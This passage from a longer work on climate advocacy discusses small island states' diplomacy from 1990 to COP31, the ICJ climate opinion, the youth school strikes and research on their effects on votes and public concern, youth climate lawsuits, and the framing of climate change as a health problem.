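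The Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted the principle behind his claim, that German property law could require a large emitter to help pay for preventing climate damage in proportion to its emissions, even if the threatened house was on another continent. But he lost because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, which it considered too low to count as a real threat. The court therefore never had to decide how much of the danger was due to RWE.

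Because Lliuya sued over a flood that hadn't happened, he had to show that it was likely enough, but not that anyone had already caused him a loss. Someone whose house is in greater danger could rely on the same principle, but would still have to prove the link between that danger and the company's emissions, which the court left undecided.

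## Giving the floor to those most exposed: small island states and frontline communities

Saúl Luciano Lliuya asked a German court to consider the danger to his house. Small island states have made a similar claim for whole countries since 1990, mostly to other governments. They had little money and few emissions to bargain with, so they relied on their combined numbers, outside expertise and the unfairness of their position.

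### A bloc with little to bargain with

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) is a negotiating bloc of 39 small island and low-lying coastal states. Bolon (2018), in *1.5 to Stay Alive*, notes that it has no charter, budget or secretariat. When its members formed it in 1990, most of the harm they feared had yet to happen. In its first report, published that year, the IPCC called small islands and atolls highly vulnerable, above all to sea-level rise.

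Governments at the UN climate talks decide by consensus because they have never agreed on voting rules. In principle, one small state can hold up a decision, but a state that objects alone comes under heavy pressure to give way. Small states are harder to ignore when they negotiate as a bloc, such as the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). *The Paris Agreement and climate change negotiations* (Ourbak and Magnan, 2017) puts AOSIS's members and observers at about a fifth of the UN's membership. Ilana Seid, who chairs the alliance, told reporters that single islands have little leverage but together can "speak pretty loudly and pretty strongly" (*With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'*, The New Indian Express).

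The island states also used outside experts. Lawyers from the London-based Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development advised the bloc from its early years. Ian Fry, an Australian who negotiated for Tuvalu, also represented the world's least developed countries, so two groups could put forward the same position.

A small delegation can gain influence by writing the first draft, since everyone else then has to argue about its wording, but it can't make them accept its demands. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool for victims of sea-level rise. Governments left the pool out of the 1992 climate convention. In 1994 AOSIS submitted a draft treaty requiring industrial countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. The cuts that governments agreed to in Kyoto in 1997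 were much smaller and had later deadlines.

### Ministers in the sea

In October 2009, a few weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, the president of the Maldives and his ministers put on diving gear and held a cabinet meeting on the seabed. They signed a document calling on all countries to cut their emissions. Bolon calls this "largely a media stunt" but also "extremely effective", because it drew international attention. The Copenhagen summit ended without a binding agreement. In 2021 Tuvalu's foreign minister, Simon Kofe, recorded his speech to that year's summit in a suit and tie, at a lectern in the sea.

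Climate Outreach's discussion groups disliked most staged pictures, but these two had an advantage over the starving polar bear. Nobody could mistake a cabinet in diving gear for a news photograph, so the picture could show a forecast without implying that it had already come true. The ministers had also chosen how to appear, which a man trapped in a flood can't do.

### How 1.5 °C got into the Paris Agreement

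From 2008, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) called on governments to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, when most discussion was about 2 °C. The slogan "1.5 to stay alive" turned a technical number into a claim about survival. In the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement*, the law professor Maxine Burkett recalls that in Copenhagen the islands' calls for 1.5 °C were mostly confined to the hallways.

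The islands then worked to get the 1.5 °C limit into the formal talks. At the 2010 summit in Cancún, they helped secure a review of whether to tighten the temperature goal. AOSIS also started a "structured expert dialogue", whose final report discussed the 1.5 °C target. It recruited allies in Africa and Asia, and by the Paris summit of 2015 more than 100 countries supported the lower limit. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had quietly assembled about 15 countries into a High Ambition Coalition, which grew to more than 100 and included the European Union and the United States.

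Paris gave the islands part of what they wanted:

| Demand | Result |
|---|---|
| A 1.5 °C limit | Countries will hold warming "well below" 2 °C and pursue efforts towards 1.5 °C |
| Recognition of loss and damage | A separate article, but a supporting decision rules out using it as a basis for liability or compensation |
| Recognition as especially vulnerable | Kept, together with the least developed countries |
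| Special access to grants for adaptation | Not obtained for islands in particular |

Ourbak and Magnan credit the islands' moral power, alliances and skilled advisers. Ourbak had worked for the French presidency of the summit, so he saw the talks from the inside but also had reason to think well of the result.

A less flattering explanation, which fits the table, is that the islands did best where the big emitters had to give up least. Burkett calls the 1.5 °C goal "almost entirely illusory" because the agreement didn't require countries to stop emitting carbon. The United States joined the High Ambition Coalition while insisting that nobody could use the loss and damage article to claim compensation.

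But convenience can't explain why governments were discussing 1.5 °C at all, since major emitters had strongly resisted it. Scientific support helped, although AOSIS had pushed for the expert process that supplied some of it. The most plausible main reason is years of coalition-building. The moral claim made the coalition easy to join and embarrassing to oppose, and big emitters could accept a goal that bound them to so little. We can't tell from one summit how much each factor mattered.

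The agreement also invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. That report, published in 2018, helped make the figure famous, including as a supposed point beyond which the harm would suddenly become much worse.

### Thirty-one years to a fund

"Loss and damage" refers both to climate harm that countries don't prevent by cutting emissions or adapting, and to the claim for help or compensation for that harm. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) asked for this kind of help in 1991, but governments didn't agree to create a fund until 2022. Pakistan, where floods had killed more than 1,700 people a few months earlier, was then leading the developing countries' negotiating group.

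The islands got their temperature goal mainly by describing a future danger, but the fund came only after decades of visible disasters. This is only one comparison, and money is always harder to get than a goal, but it is a reason to doubt that moral standing alone can make governments pay for harm that has only been predicted.

The fund is also small. Venn (2026) reports in *Reinforcement or Resistance?* that the fund's first call for proposals offered $250 million. According to Hürriyet Daily News, 119 developing countries had submitted 176 requests by November 2026, totaling about $2.8 billion, or roughly eleven times the amount on offer.

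### From a classroom in Vanuatu to The Hague

For years AOSIS's negotiators made little use of human rights law and mostly kept to the language of the climate treaties. The push for a broader legal argument came from 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Vanuatu. In 2019 they formed Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change and started a campaign to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what international law requires of states on climate change.

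Because students can't put a question to the court directly, the group needed a government to seek a request from the UN General Assembly. Vanuatu took up the idea and recruited other governments. In March 2023 the Assembly agreed by consensus to request an advisory opinion, with 132 states co-sponsoring the resolution. Venn writes that states later made more than 90 written and oral statements, the most in any advisory case.

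The court's 15 judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. *Leveraging the ICJ Climate Ruling at COP30 to Unlock Ambition*, a guide by Pacific campaigners at PICAN, summarises the central finding that every state has a legal duty to use stringent due diligence to prevent significant climate harm. The duty also exists outside the climate treaties, so a state can't escape it by leaving them. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the breach, guarantee not to repeat it and make full reparation, depending on the circumstances.

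The judges also used what the islands had won earlier. Dehon explains in *COP30's Global 'Collective Effort'* that the judges treated formal decisions at UN climate summits as agreements that bear on how to read the treaties. Later summits had put more weight on 1.5 °C than Paris did, and the court took that figure, once a slogan in the Copenhagen hallways, to be the main temperature goal.

However, the opinion isn't binding, and it didn't find any country liable. The judges said that linking one state's conduct to a particular climate harm is harder than tracing local pollution but not impossible, and that courts would have to decide case by case. A claimant would still face the attribution problems that the court in Lliuya's case never had to resolve.

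### Where the islands could win a vote, and where they couldn't

Four months after the opinion, governments met in Belém, Brazil, for COP30, the UN climate summit. Vanuatu wanted the summit's decisions to recognise the opinion, but none of them mentioned it. The Arab Group objected that the opinion wasn't legally binding and that the talks were about cooperation rather than litigation. Climate.Table's *COP30* (2025) reported that oil states had blocked the subject while the EU held back.

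Venn thinks the opinion may have hardened some governments' opposition to binding duties. But she also found that it emboldened island negotiators, and that a decision on loss and damage used some of the same ideas about human rights and the best available science. It is hard to say whether the opinion led to that wording, since some of the human rights language was already in the Paris Agreement.

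Vanuatu then went back to the General Assembly, where a majority can win. According to a machine-made transcript, UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), Vanuatu's delegate described 11 rounds of consultations over four months and assured the Assembly that the draft resolution did not assign responsibility to any state. A group of mostly oil-exporting countries proposed four amendments. Kuwait wanted to delete the paragraph that kept the opinion on the Assembly's agenda. Algeria complained that the draft dwelt on emission cuts and neglected rich countries' duty to provide money. That objection was awkward for island states because they want the money too. Vanuatu replied that the amendments would weaken the text on both ambition and equity.

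On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. allAfrica's *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling* (2026) lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. No country had forced a vote in 2023, when the Assembly put the question to the court, and the divisions appeared once the court had given an answer that somebody might use in litigation.

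That majority didn't help at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, where governments again needed consensus. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed an overarching political statement, or cover decision, called the Antalya Pact. According to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*, the pact reaffirmed the 1.5 °C goal and acknowledged that temperatures were likely to pass it in the coming years, but didn't explicitly recognise the need to move away from fossil fuels. Global Voices reported that nearly 40 countries objected, including the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama, as well as the EU and the UK. The summit ended on 22 November 2026 without the pact.

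AOSIS said that many of its members could not support the text. It listed six demands that the text had not met clearly enough, including the transition away from fossil fuels, a process for tripling adaptation finance by 2035 and recognition of the court's opinion (ABC Color, *Pequeños Estados insulares expresan decepción con la COP31*, 2026). It also wanted to save parts of the draft, such as the promise on adaptation finance, before the end of 2027.

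The bloc may have been less united than this suggests. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, write that some AOSIS members joined the EU in demanding a roadmap away from fossil fuels, while others asked the hosts to leave out anything that lacked consensus. They blame the EU for the collapse and rely on unnamed sources, so their account needs some caution, but it isn't surprising that 39 countries with different economies disagree about fuel.

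Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) notes that governments adopted many separate decisions, though those on support for countries struck by disasters were fairly limited or procedural. In Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026), Jasper Inventor of Greenpeace said that opponents had stopped a bad deal, but that leaving with no deal was still a failure for frontline communities. The islands had enough support to help block a text they disliked, but no way to make Saudi Arabia or the absent United States accept a better one.

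### Choosing and supporting a witness

A frontline community is a group that suffers the harm earliest or worst, and it has usually contributed little to it. Rich countries have frontline communities too. In 2019 eight people from the Torres Strait Islands, between Australia and New Guinea, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that Australia had failed to protect them from the effects of climate change. The committee found in 2022 that Australia had violated their rights to home, family life and culture. In 2025 an Australian court dismissed a separate claim by two community leaders from the islands, although the judge accepted that climate change was already damaging their home.

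A campaign that wants people from exposed communities to speak in public must first decide who chooses them. Organisers tend to pick fluent speakers with dramatic stories, who may have little support among their neighbours. An open selection process reduces that risk. For a UN summit in 2014, civil society groups considered more than 500 nominees, and the Marshallese poet Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner opened the meeting with a poem to her baby daughter. For a parliamentary hearing, it may be better to let the community choose, with a preference for someone who votes in the chairman's district.

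The witness should talk about what she knows. She can say that the sea came into her kitchen twice last winter, and a scientist can explain how much global warming contributed. If she makes both claims, a hostile questioner can discredit her account of the flooding by attacking her on the science, much as one mistaken caption discredited the polar bear video.

The campaign should also pay for her travel and lost wages, find an interpreter if she needs one, and warn her about likely questions and online abuse. She should be able to correct the edited film and to withdraw. Someone should call her a month later, after the journalists have gone, to tell her what resulted from her taking part.

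### What testimony does to an audience

Experiments offer modest support for using testimony. Abel Gustafson and colleagues played moderate and conservative Americans a radio story about a hunter and angler from North Carolina who described how warming was affecting the places he loved. Listeners became somewhat more likely to accept that climate change was happening and to see it as a risk, apparently because the story made them feel worry and compassion. It probably helped that the speaker resembled his audience.

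Distant witnesses may be less persuasive to some audiences. P. Sol Hart and Erik Nisbet gave 240 people in upstate New York a story about farm workers whom climate change might expose to disease. When the story said the workers lived far away, Republicans who read it supported climate policy less than Republicans who read no story, while Democrats who read it supported climate policy more. The experiment was small and dates from before 2012, but it suggests that campaigns shouldn't assume islanders' testimony will persuade conservative American voters.

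The finding that one named victim moves people more than a statistic is also less secure than fundraisers think. In a 2007 experiment, people gave more than twice as much to a hungry girl shown with her name and photograph as to a cause described in numbers. A later review of 41 studies found a very small average effect, and a 2023 attempt to repeat the experiment with about 1,000 people found none.

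There is less evidence about justice frames, which present climate change as a wrong that some people do to others. In a survey across 11 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues found that about two-thirds of people had never heard of "climate justice", although most agreed with its main claims. Those who agreed more strongly were also more supportive of climate policy, but this may be because people who already want climate policy find such claims appealing. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in four rich countries to choose between hypothetical climate treaties, and found that people preferred treaties in which countries paid according to their emissions to those in which only rich countries paid. Campaigners may therefore win more support by arguing that polluters should pay than by arguing that the rich should.

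These experiments measured the reactions of members of the public. Island ambassadors are mostly trying to influence ministers and judges, and researchers can't randomly assign some climate summits to hear testimony and others not to.

### Objections to the sinking island

Bolon oversimplifies in writing that Tuvalu, the Maldives and several other countries will "disappear completely" if the sea keeps rising at its current rate. Waves and storms build atoll islands from loose coral and sand, and can add land as well as remove it. Paul Kench and two colleagues compared aerial photographs and satellite images of Tuvalu's 101 islands and found that their total area grew by 2.9% between 1971 and 2014, even though the sea around them rose. Virginie Duvat reviewed 709 atoll islands and found that almost nine in ten had been stable or had grown in recent decades.

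Enele Sopoaga, then Tuvalu's prime minister, replied that his country had gained no additional habitable land. His objection is serious, because sand can pile up at one end of an island while salt water spoils the wells at the other, and past growth doesn't guarantee that islands will keep up with faster sea-level rise. Still, campaigners should talk about drinking water, floods and crops rather than a date on which the country vanishes. If they predict that an island will sink and it grows instead, opponents can use the measurement to attack their whole case.

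Another objection is that the image of a sinking island portrays islanders only as victims. The geographer Carol Farbotko has argued that outsiders came to see Tuvalu's disappearance as the proof that climate change was real, as though its people mattered mainly as evidence. The image can also discourage help, since governments may see little point in building sea walls or schools in a country they assume is lost.

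Many islanders reject the role of victim. In 2014 the Pacific Climate Warriors paddled canoes into the path of coal ships at the Australian port of Newcastle, under the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting." At COP31 Atiterentaai Rinimarawa, a 24-year-old delegate from Kiribati, said, "We are not asking for sympathy," and called for justice and real action. Tonga and its neighbours also describe themselves as "big ocean states", because they control far more sea than land. Still, island governments helped create the image of sinking islands, and it has been useful to them. A minister can reasonably publicise the danger to his country and still resent outsiders who treat it as doomed.

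The charge of tokenism is harder to answer. Organisers can applaud a witness in the opening session and then exclude her when officials write the text. Many small delegations can't afford to send enough people to follow every negotiation. At COP30 the students' campaign won praise in the meeting rooms, but the decisions didn't mention it. Sindra Sharma of the Pacific Islands Climate Action Network told RNZ (2025) that the summit felt like "just a waste of time".

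Other islanders think the talks are worth keeping because having little influence in them is better than having none. After COP31 the Bahamian prime minister, Philip Davis, said his country would return to "the one place where a small nation can stand as an equal". Some are also trying a forum where reluctant states can't block the result. Global Voices reports that St Vincent and the Grenadines has joined a bloc of about 30 countries that is working on a treaty to phase out fossil fuels and will hold its next conference in Tuvalu.

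## Letting the young speak for the future

Islanders can describe what the sea has already done to their homes. But much of the harm from today's emissions will fall on people who can't yet describe it, because it hasn't happened to them or they haven't been born. So campaigners have turned to children. A girl born in 2010 will be 70 in 2080, so she can say that a forecast for that year is about her own life. She is claiming intergenerational standing, a right to be heard because she will bear the consequences.

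In 1992 Severn Cullis-Suzuki, a 12-year-old Canadian, told the UN's Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that she was fighting for her future. Climate harm was then mostly a forecast. Her speech became famous, but the first mass movement of children, the school strikes, began 26 years later in Sweden, after a summer of record heat and forest fires. So a child can speak for the future before much harm is visible, but it is less clear that doing so will start a mass movement that early.

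### What the claim proves

The argument starts from the principle that people should have some say in decisions that will hurt them. Today's decisions about emissions will affect children for longer than they affect the adults who make them, and children can't vote. So adults should find some other way to listen to them.

That seems right, but it is only a reason to listen to the children. They also have an interest in limiting the cost of climate policy, since they will spend their working lives paying for whatever governments choose. And the claim is strongest when the harm is several decades away. If the danger is ten years off, as some young campaigners on AI believe, most of today's adults will live to face it too.

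Campaigners often want children to speak for the unborn as well as themselves, which is harder to justify. Ice sheets will go on melting long after today's schoolchildren are dead. A sea wall that holds until 2100 and then fails might suit a girl born in 2010, but not her great-grandchildren. The unborn also can't choose her to represent them. She shares more of the future with them than any adult does, so her interests are a reasonable guide to theirs for perhaps 80 years, but after that she can guess what they will need no better than an adult can.

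Young people have a stake in the future, but they can't speak about it from experience, as an islander can about her flooded kitchen. Greta Thunberg, the Swedish pupil who started the strikes, dealt with this by referring factual questions to researchers. In September 2019 she submitted the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C to the US Congress as her testimony and said, "I want you to listen to the scientists." In March of that year Christian Lindner, the leader of Germany's liberal party, had said that climate policy was a matter for professionals. More than 26,000 scientists in Germany, Austria and Switzerland then signed a statement that the strikers' concerns were justified.

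This division of labour made the strikers hard to discredit, but scientists can't choose a policy for them. Research can show how fast emissions must fall to meet a target, but people can still disagree about whether to use a carbon tax, nuclear power or a ban on petrol cars. A minister can easily praise a demand to heed the science and then do very little.

### An act that anyone could copy

On 20 August 2018 Thunberg, then 15, skipped school and sat outside the Swedish parliament with a hand-painted sign. She went back every school day until the general election three weeks later, and then every Friday.

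Any pupil with a piece of cardboard could do the same the following week, without money or an organisation. Böken (2023), in *Global Networks, Local Protests*, tracked how the strikes spread between European towns with social media connections. He used the weather, which keeps some people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, to separate the influence of one town on another from their shared opinions. On average, a week of protests set off protests in 0.28 other places. If the effects add up, a town that struck on four Fridays in a row would set off protests in about one other town.

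It also mattered that pupils missed lessons. Each lost only a little class time, but everyone could see the absences, and head teachers and ministers had to decide whether to punish children for acting on what they had learned in science lessons. When British pupils walked out in February 2019, the prime minister's office complained about wasted lesson time. A Saturday march would have avoided that argument, but it would probably have received less news coverage.

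*The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) describes how fast the strikes grew in Germany. By late January 2019, about 50,000 people had taken part in around 50 places, and an estimated 300,000 joined the first global strike on 15 March. Clean Energy Wire puts the peak at 1.4 million, the organisers' count for 20 September. Worldwide, organisers claimed at least six million strikers that week.

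### Whether children can persuade their parents

The best experiment on children's influence tested school lessons, before the strikes began. In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, Lawson and five colleagues (2019) randomly assigned science teachers in coastal North Carolina to teach either a course on climate and local wildlife or their usual lessons. Pupils in the climate course, aged 10 to 14, also did an outdoor project and interviewed their parents about changes in the weather. The final analysis covered 15 teachers and 238 families.

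On a scale from −8 to +8, concern rose by 2.05 points more among children who took the course than among other children, and by 4.29 points more among their parents than among the other children's parents. Fathers and conservative parents, who had started least concerned, changed most, and daughters were more persuasive than sons.

Those effects are very large compared with the two or three points on a hundred-point scale that messages produced in the 63-country study. But only 43% of eligible households responded, and 15 teachers is a small number to randomise. Oddly, the parents also shifted twice as far as the children who were supposed to be persuading them. Lawson and her colleagues stress that the course never dealt with parents directly, but parents who have to answer a child's questions about the weather also do some thinking of their own. The study also tested schoolwork rather than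 school strikes, so its results may not apply to strikes.

### What the strikes did to votes

Fabel and colleagues could not randomise strikes, so they looked for differences between German counties. They collected the dates and places of 3,906 climate protests in 2019 and used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had travelled to them from each county. They compared those estimates with the change in the Green Party's vote since the previous election of the same kind.

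The Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher. That is about 5% of their previous average share of 15.4% (the 0.5% printed in the paper is apparently an error). Turnout hardly changed, so the gain seems to have come from people switching parties.

Counties that were already turning towards the Greens may have produced both more strikers and more Green voters, but the researchers found no sign of this in earlier elections. They also compared counties by how much unusual rain fell on the day of the first global strike, since rain kept people away. This gave a smaller effect of 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.85, which only just excludes zero. An earlier version of the analysis, publicised by the ifo Institute (2022), attributed about 0.45 points of a 6.3-point Green gain to the strikes, so on that estimate the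 Greens would have made most of that gain without them.

A survey of 76,563 people suggests how the strikes may have worked. For each standard deviation increase in local protest, the share of parents living with children under 18 who said they would switch to the Greens rose by 0.46 points. People without children at home showed no significant change. That fits the idea that children persuaded their parents. But Fabel and colleagues also found that strikes led local newspapers to print more about climate change and members of parliament to tweet more about it, which could also have influenced voters without children. And a rise of half a point among parents, who are a minority of voters, looks too small to produce a rise of three-quarters of a point across the electorate, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. The evidence linking the strikes to votes is therefore more convincing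 than the explanation that children persuaded their parents.

The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review* (2026) describes a study by Schürmann in which German legislators posted more about climate change, and discussed climate policy more in parliamentary debates, after strikes in their districts. The fund finances disruptive protest, so it has an interest in such findings.

### What they did to public concern

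Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, compared 24,535 responses to a year-round German survey, given in the two weeks before and after prominent climate protests between 2016 and 2020. The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. The difference was 0.98 points for school strikes alone and 1.62 points for blockades of coal mines and roads, though the gap between these two figures could easily be chance.

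A one-point rise is small, but 81% of Germans were already concerned in 2015, so there weren't many left to persuade. The rise was larger when prior concern was lower. It came from fewer people being unconcerned, with no detectable increase in the share who were very concerned.

When people are compared before and after an event, something else that happened in between may explain the difference. On 20 September 2019, for example, the German government announced its own climate package. The result does still hold when any single protest is left out. *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* (Streyczek, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It found that support for the Greens rose a day or two *before* road blockades by Last Generation, a later German group, perhaps because the same news stirred up both voters and activists. News is less likely to have determined the timing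 of the global school strikes, because organisers announced the dates well in advance.

The biggest change was in the priority people gave the environment. Fabel and colleagues report that the share of Germans naming it among the country's most pressing problems rose from around 10% to almost 60% during 2019. The strikes probably contributed a good deal to that rise, but nobody has worked out how much.

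Evidence about Thunberg herself is weaker. For *The Greta Thunberg Effect* (2021), Sabherwal, Ballew and colleagues surveyed 1,303 American adults in November 2019. People who knew more about her were more willing to vote, donate or protest over climate change, partly because they had more faith that people like them could make a difference. This held after the researchers allowed for general support for climate activists. But people who already plan to protest are more likely to read about a famous protester. In The Conversation's *Greta Thunberg effect*, the researchers say they can't be sure the effect is hers rather than that of climate activism in general.

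### After the peak

When the pandemic closed schools in early 2020, pupils could no longer strike by walking out of class. Bitschnau (2024), in *Seeking attention, provoking reactance*, treats this as the end of the period when Fridays for Future, the strikers' movement, dominated climate activism in Western Europe. More radical groups took over, many of which preferred civil disobedience to mass rallies. The median protest by one of these groups, Last Generation, had ten participants.

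The strikes continued, but by 2026 they had not again drawn crowds as large as those of 2019. In Germany, organisers counted 620,000 people in September 2021, 250,000 in September 2023 and 75,000 in September 2024. The German Greens' share of the vote in European elections fell from 20.5% in 2019 to 11.9% in 2024, and from about a third to 11% among voters under 25.

A movement whose members are entitled to speak because they are young has to keep replacing them as they get older. Thunberg, for example, finished school in June 2023 and could no longer strike from it. The school strike movement also had troubles specific to it, including a public split between its German branch and Thunberg over the war in Gaza.

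### Counting a lifetime of heatwaves

The claim that young people will suffer more from climate change than their grandparents is weak without a number. Until 2021 climate scientists didn't have one, because they usually compared periods, such as the end of this century with the present, instead of following people through their lives. In ISIpedia's *The kids aren't alright*, the Brussels climate scientist Wim Thiery explains that an audience member at one of his lectures asked whether a 15-year-old would face more climate impacts than a 60-year-old, and so have a better claim to sue. He realised that the data existed but nobody had put them together.

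Thiery and his colleagues took climate model projections for each country and added up the extreme events that an average person born in a given year would live through. They counted a heatwave as extreme if it was a once-in-100-years event before industrialisation, and counted at most one a year. According to Carbon Brief's *Today's youth will face 'unmatched' climate extremes compared to older generations*, the global average is four such heatwaves in the lifetime of someone born in 1960. For someone born in 2020, it is 30 if countries only keep the pledges they had made by then, or 18 if warming stops at 1.5 °C.

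Grant, Vanderkelen and colleagues (2025), in *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes*, asked how many people will have a lifetime that would have been almost impossible without warming. Take someone who spends her whole life in Brussels. In the old climate, a life of 80 years would have included a one-in-100-year heatwave 0.8 times on average. The researchers simulated 40,000 pre-industrial lifetimes and found that only about one in 10,000 would include more than six. They then counted the heatwaves in real lifetimes:

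| Warming by 2100 | Born in 1960 | Born in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 3 | Nearly 11 |
| 2.5 °C | 3 | 18 |
| 3.5 °C | 3 | 26 |

The person born in 1960 stays below six whatever governments do, while the one born in 2020 exceeds six even at 1.5 °C of warming. The useful comparison for a campaigner is down the last column, which shows that governments can still spare the child born in 2020 about 15 heatwaves. By 2020 it was too late for them to do the same for the person born in 1960. Worldwide, 52% of people born in 2020 will have unprecedented exposure to heatwaves at 1.5 °C and 92% at 3.5 °C.

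These figures describe exposure, not injury. Grant and colleagues leave out air conditioning and people moving house, and a heatwave that is extreme for Brussels may be an ordinary week in Seville. According to ISIpedia, the results are less reliable for smaller areas, so the Brussels figures are better as an illustration than as a forecast for one city. But Thiery's team ignored the length and intensity of each heatwave, which probably makes the comparison too mild.

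### What courts asked the young to prove

Courts usually require a claimant who has been harmed or soon will be, which makes it hard to sue over harm expected in, say, 2080. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging on behalf of unborn generations. Most later judges have instead treated young people as suing for themselves.

In 2021 Germany's constitutional court found a present injury that did not depend on climate damage having already occurred. Luisa Neubauer, a leading German climate striker, and other young people had challenged the country's 2019 climate law, which required emissions to fall 55% below 1990 levels by 2030 but said too little about what would follow. The judges rejected the claim that the state had already failed in its duty to protect them from climate change, but accepted that the law threatened their freedom. They reasoned that if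 Germany used up most of its remaining emissions budget by 2030, later governments would have to cut emissions so fast that they would restrict almost everything people do, and that the law was already making this hard to avoid.

This reasoning works because total emissions are limited, so the more one decade emits, the less the next can. The judges said the complainants were defending their own future freedom, not the rights of the unborn. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The Loop's *Five years of Fridays for Future* notes that the ruling followed the protests, but the order of events doesn't show that the strikers influenced the judges.

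In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people relied on harm they had already suffered. Montana's constitution promises a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations, yet state law barred officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects such as coal mines. At the trial in 2023, the plaintiffs described wildfire smoke that made their asthma worse and drought on a family ranch. The judge accepted these injuries, along with distress at what was happening to the land around them, but she didn't accept that distress at the state's inaction was enough by itself. Montana's Supreme Court upheld her decision by six to one in December 2024, and said that an injury still counts even if everyone suffers it. The ruling stopped officials from ignoring emissions, but it didn't order the state to reduce them.

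The 21 young Americans in *Juliana v. United States* also had present injuries, but lost. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that some of them had suffered concrete harm, including one who had repeatedly fled his flooded home. But the plaintiffs wanted a court-ordered plan to phase out fossil fuels, and two of the three judges ruled that only Congress and the president could provide that. The plaintiffs kept trying for years, but the case ended in March 2025, almost ten years after it began, when the Supreme Court refused to hear it.

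International bodies have mostly told young climate claimants to go to their national courts first. In 2021 a UN committee gave Thunberg and 15 others that answer, though it accepted that they had shown personal harm from climate change. The European Court of Human Rights gave six young Portuguese applicants a similar answer in April 2024. Although they had more years of climate change ahead of them, the court ruled that same day in favour of an association of older Swiss women, whose members could point to what heat already does to people their age.

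So whether young claimants need a present climate injury, and whether having one is enough, depends on what right they can invoke and what they want the judge to do. The Pacific students who took their question to the world court avoided some of this difficulty because they asked for an opinion, not a remedy.

### The burden on children

Adults who applaud a child for demanding action can leave her responsible for achieving it. Donald Trump, then in his first term as US president, publicly mocked Thunberg when she was 16. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 59% said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show whether campaigning makes this distress better or worse. Some young people may feel less helpless when they campaign with thousands of others, but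 that may not help someone who has become the face of the whole cause. Rotating speakers is safer than building a campaign around one child, because she can't know whether she will still want to be famous as an adult.

### Backlash, and the young people who stayed away

There is less evidence of backlash than the abuse might suggest. Brehm and Gruhl broke down their results by age, sex, income, education and politics and found no group whose concern fell significantly after protests. Concern also rose among right-leaning Germans. The American results are less encouraging. Among conservatives, Sabherwal and colleagues found no direct link between knowing about Thunberg and willingness to act, only a weak indirect one through faith in collective action. Neither study measured anger at the protesters, and people can dislike protesters who make them more worried about the climate.

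A more serious weakness is that the strikers represented only part of their generation. In DW's *Are Germany's youth a new political force?*, the analyst Martin Fuchs points to class, noting that many strikers came from academically selective schools. Surveys of strikers in other European cities in 2019 found that many were girls and many had well-educated parents. The Loop partly disagrees, saying that the movement politicised young people from varied backgrounds.

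The best-known strikers were also European, although children in sub-Saharan Africa face a larger increase in extreme events. In January 2020 the Associated Press cropped the Ugandan activist Vanessa Nakate out of a photograph taken in Davos, leaving Thunberg and three other white activists.

Young people also don't always agree with the people who speak for them. In Germany's 2025 election, 21% of voters aged 18 to 24 chose the far-right AfD, which opposes most climate policy, and about 10% chose the Greens. Those AfD voters will live as far into the century as the strikers, so they have the same standing to speak for the future.

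## Presenting climate change as a health problem

Campaigners who present climate change as a health problem talk about illness and death now instead of a future environmental loss, such as a vanished ice sheet, and ask doctors and nurses to describe the harm. A doctor can talk about the patients who came in during last week's heatwave, whereas a school striker mostly talks about harm she expects. In 2009 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* and University College London called climate change the biggest global health threat of the 21st century. By then, Stott and his colleagues had linked Europe's 2003 summer heatwave to emissions, so some of the harm was already visible, although most of what the commission feared was still a forecast.

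### Three claims in one slogan

"Climate change is a health problem" can mean three different things, and campaigns often merge them:

- Warming harms health. Heat strains the heart, mosquitoes carry dengue into places that used to be too cold for them, and wildfires fill towns with smoke.
- Burning fuel harms health. Fine particles and gases from exhausts and chimneys damage people's lungs and hearts, whatever happens to the temperature.
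- Cutting emissions brings quick health gains, mainly because it cleans the air.

In 2025, the Lancet Countdown, an international research team that reports on climate and health every year, estimated that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. It also estimated that air pollution from fossil fuels killed about 2.5 million people in 2022, and that burning less coal prevented about 160,000 deaths a year between 2010 and 2022. Even the heat figure includes some people who would have died of heat without climate change.

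Of these health harms, air pollution is the most immediate and the least related to the climate. A child who lives beside a busy road breathes exhaust the same morning it is emitted, and it would make her wheeze even if carbon dioxide trapped no heat. In December 1952, a smog made largely of coal smoke killed thousands of Londoners, decades before global warming became a political issue.

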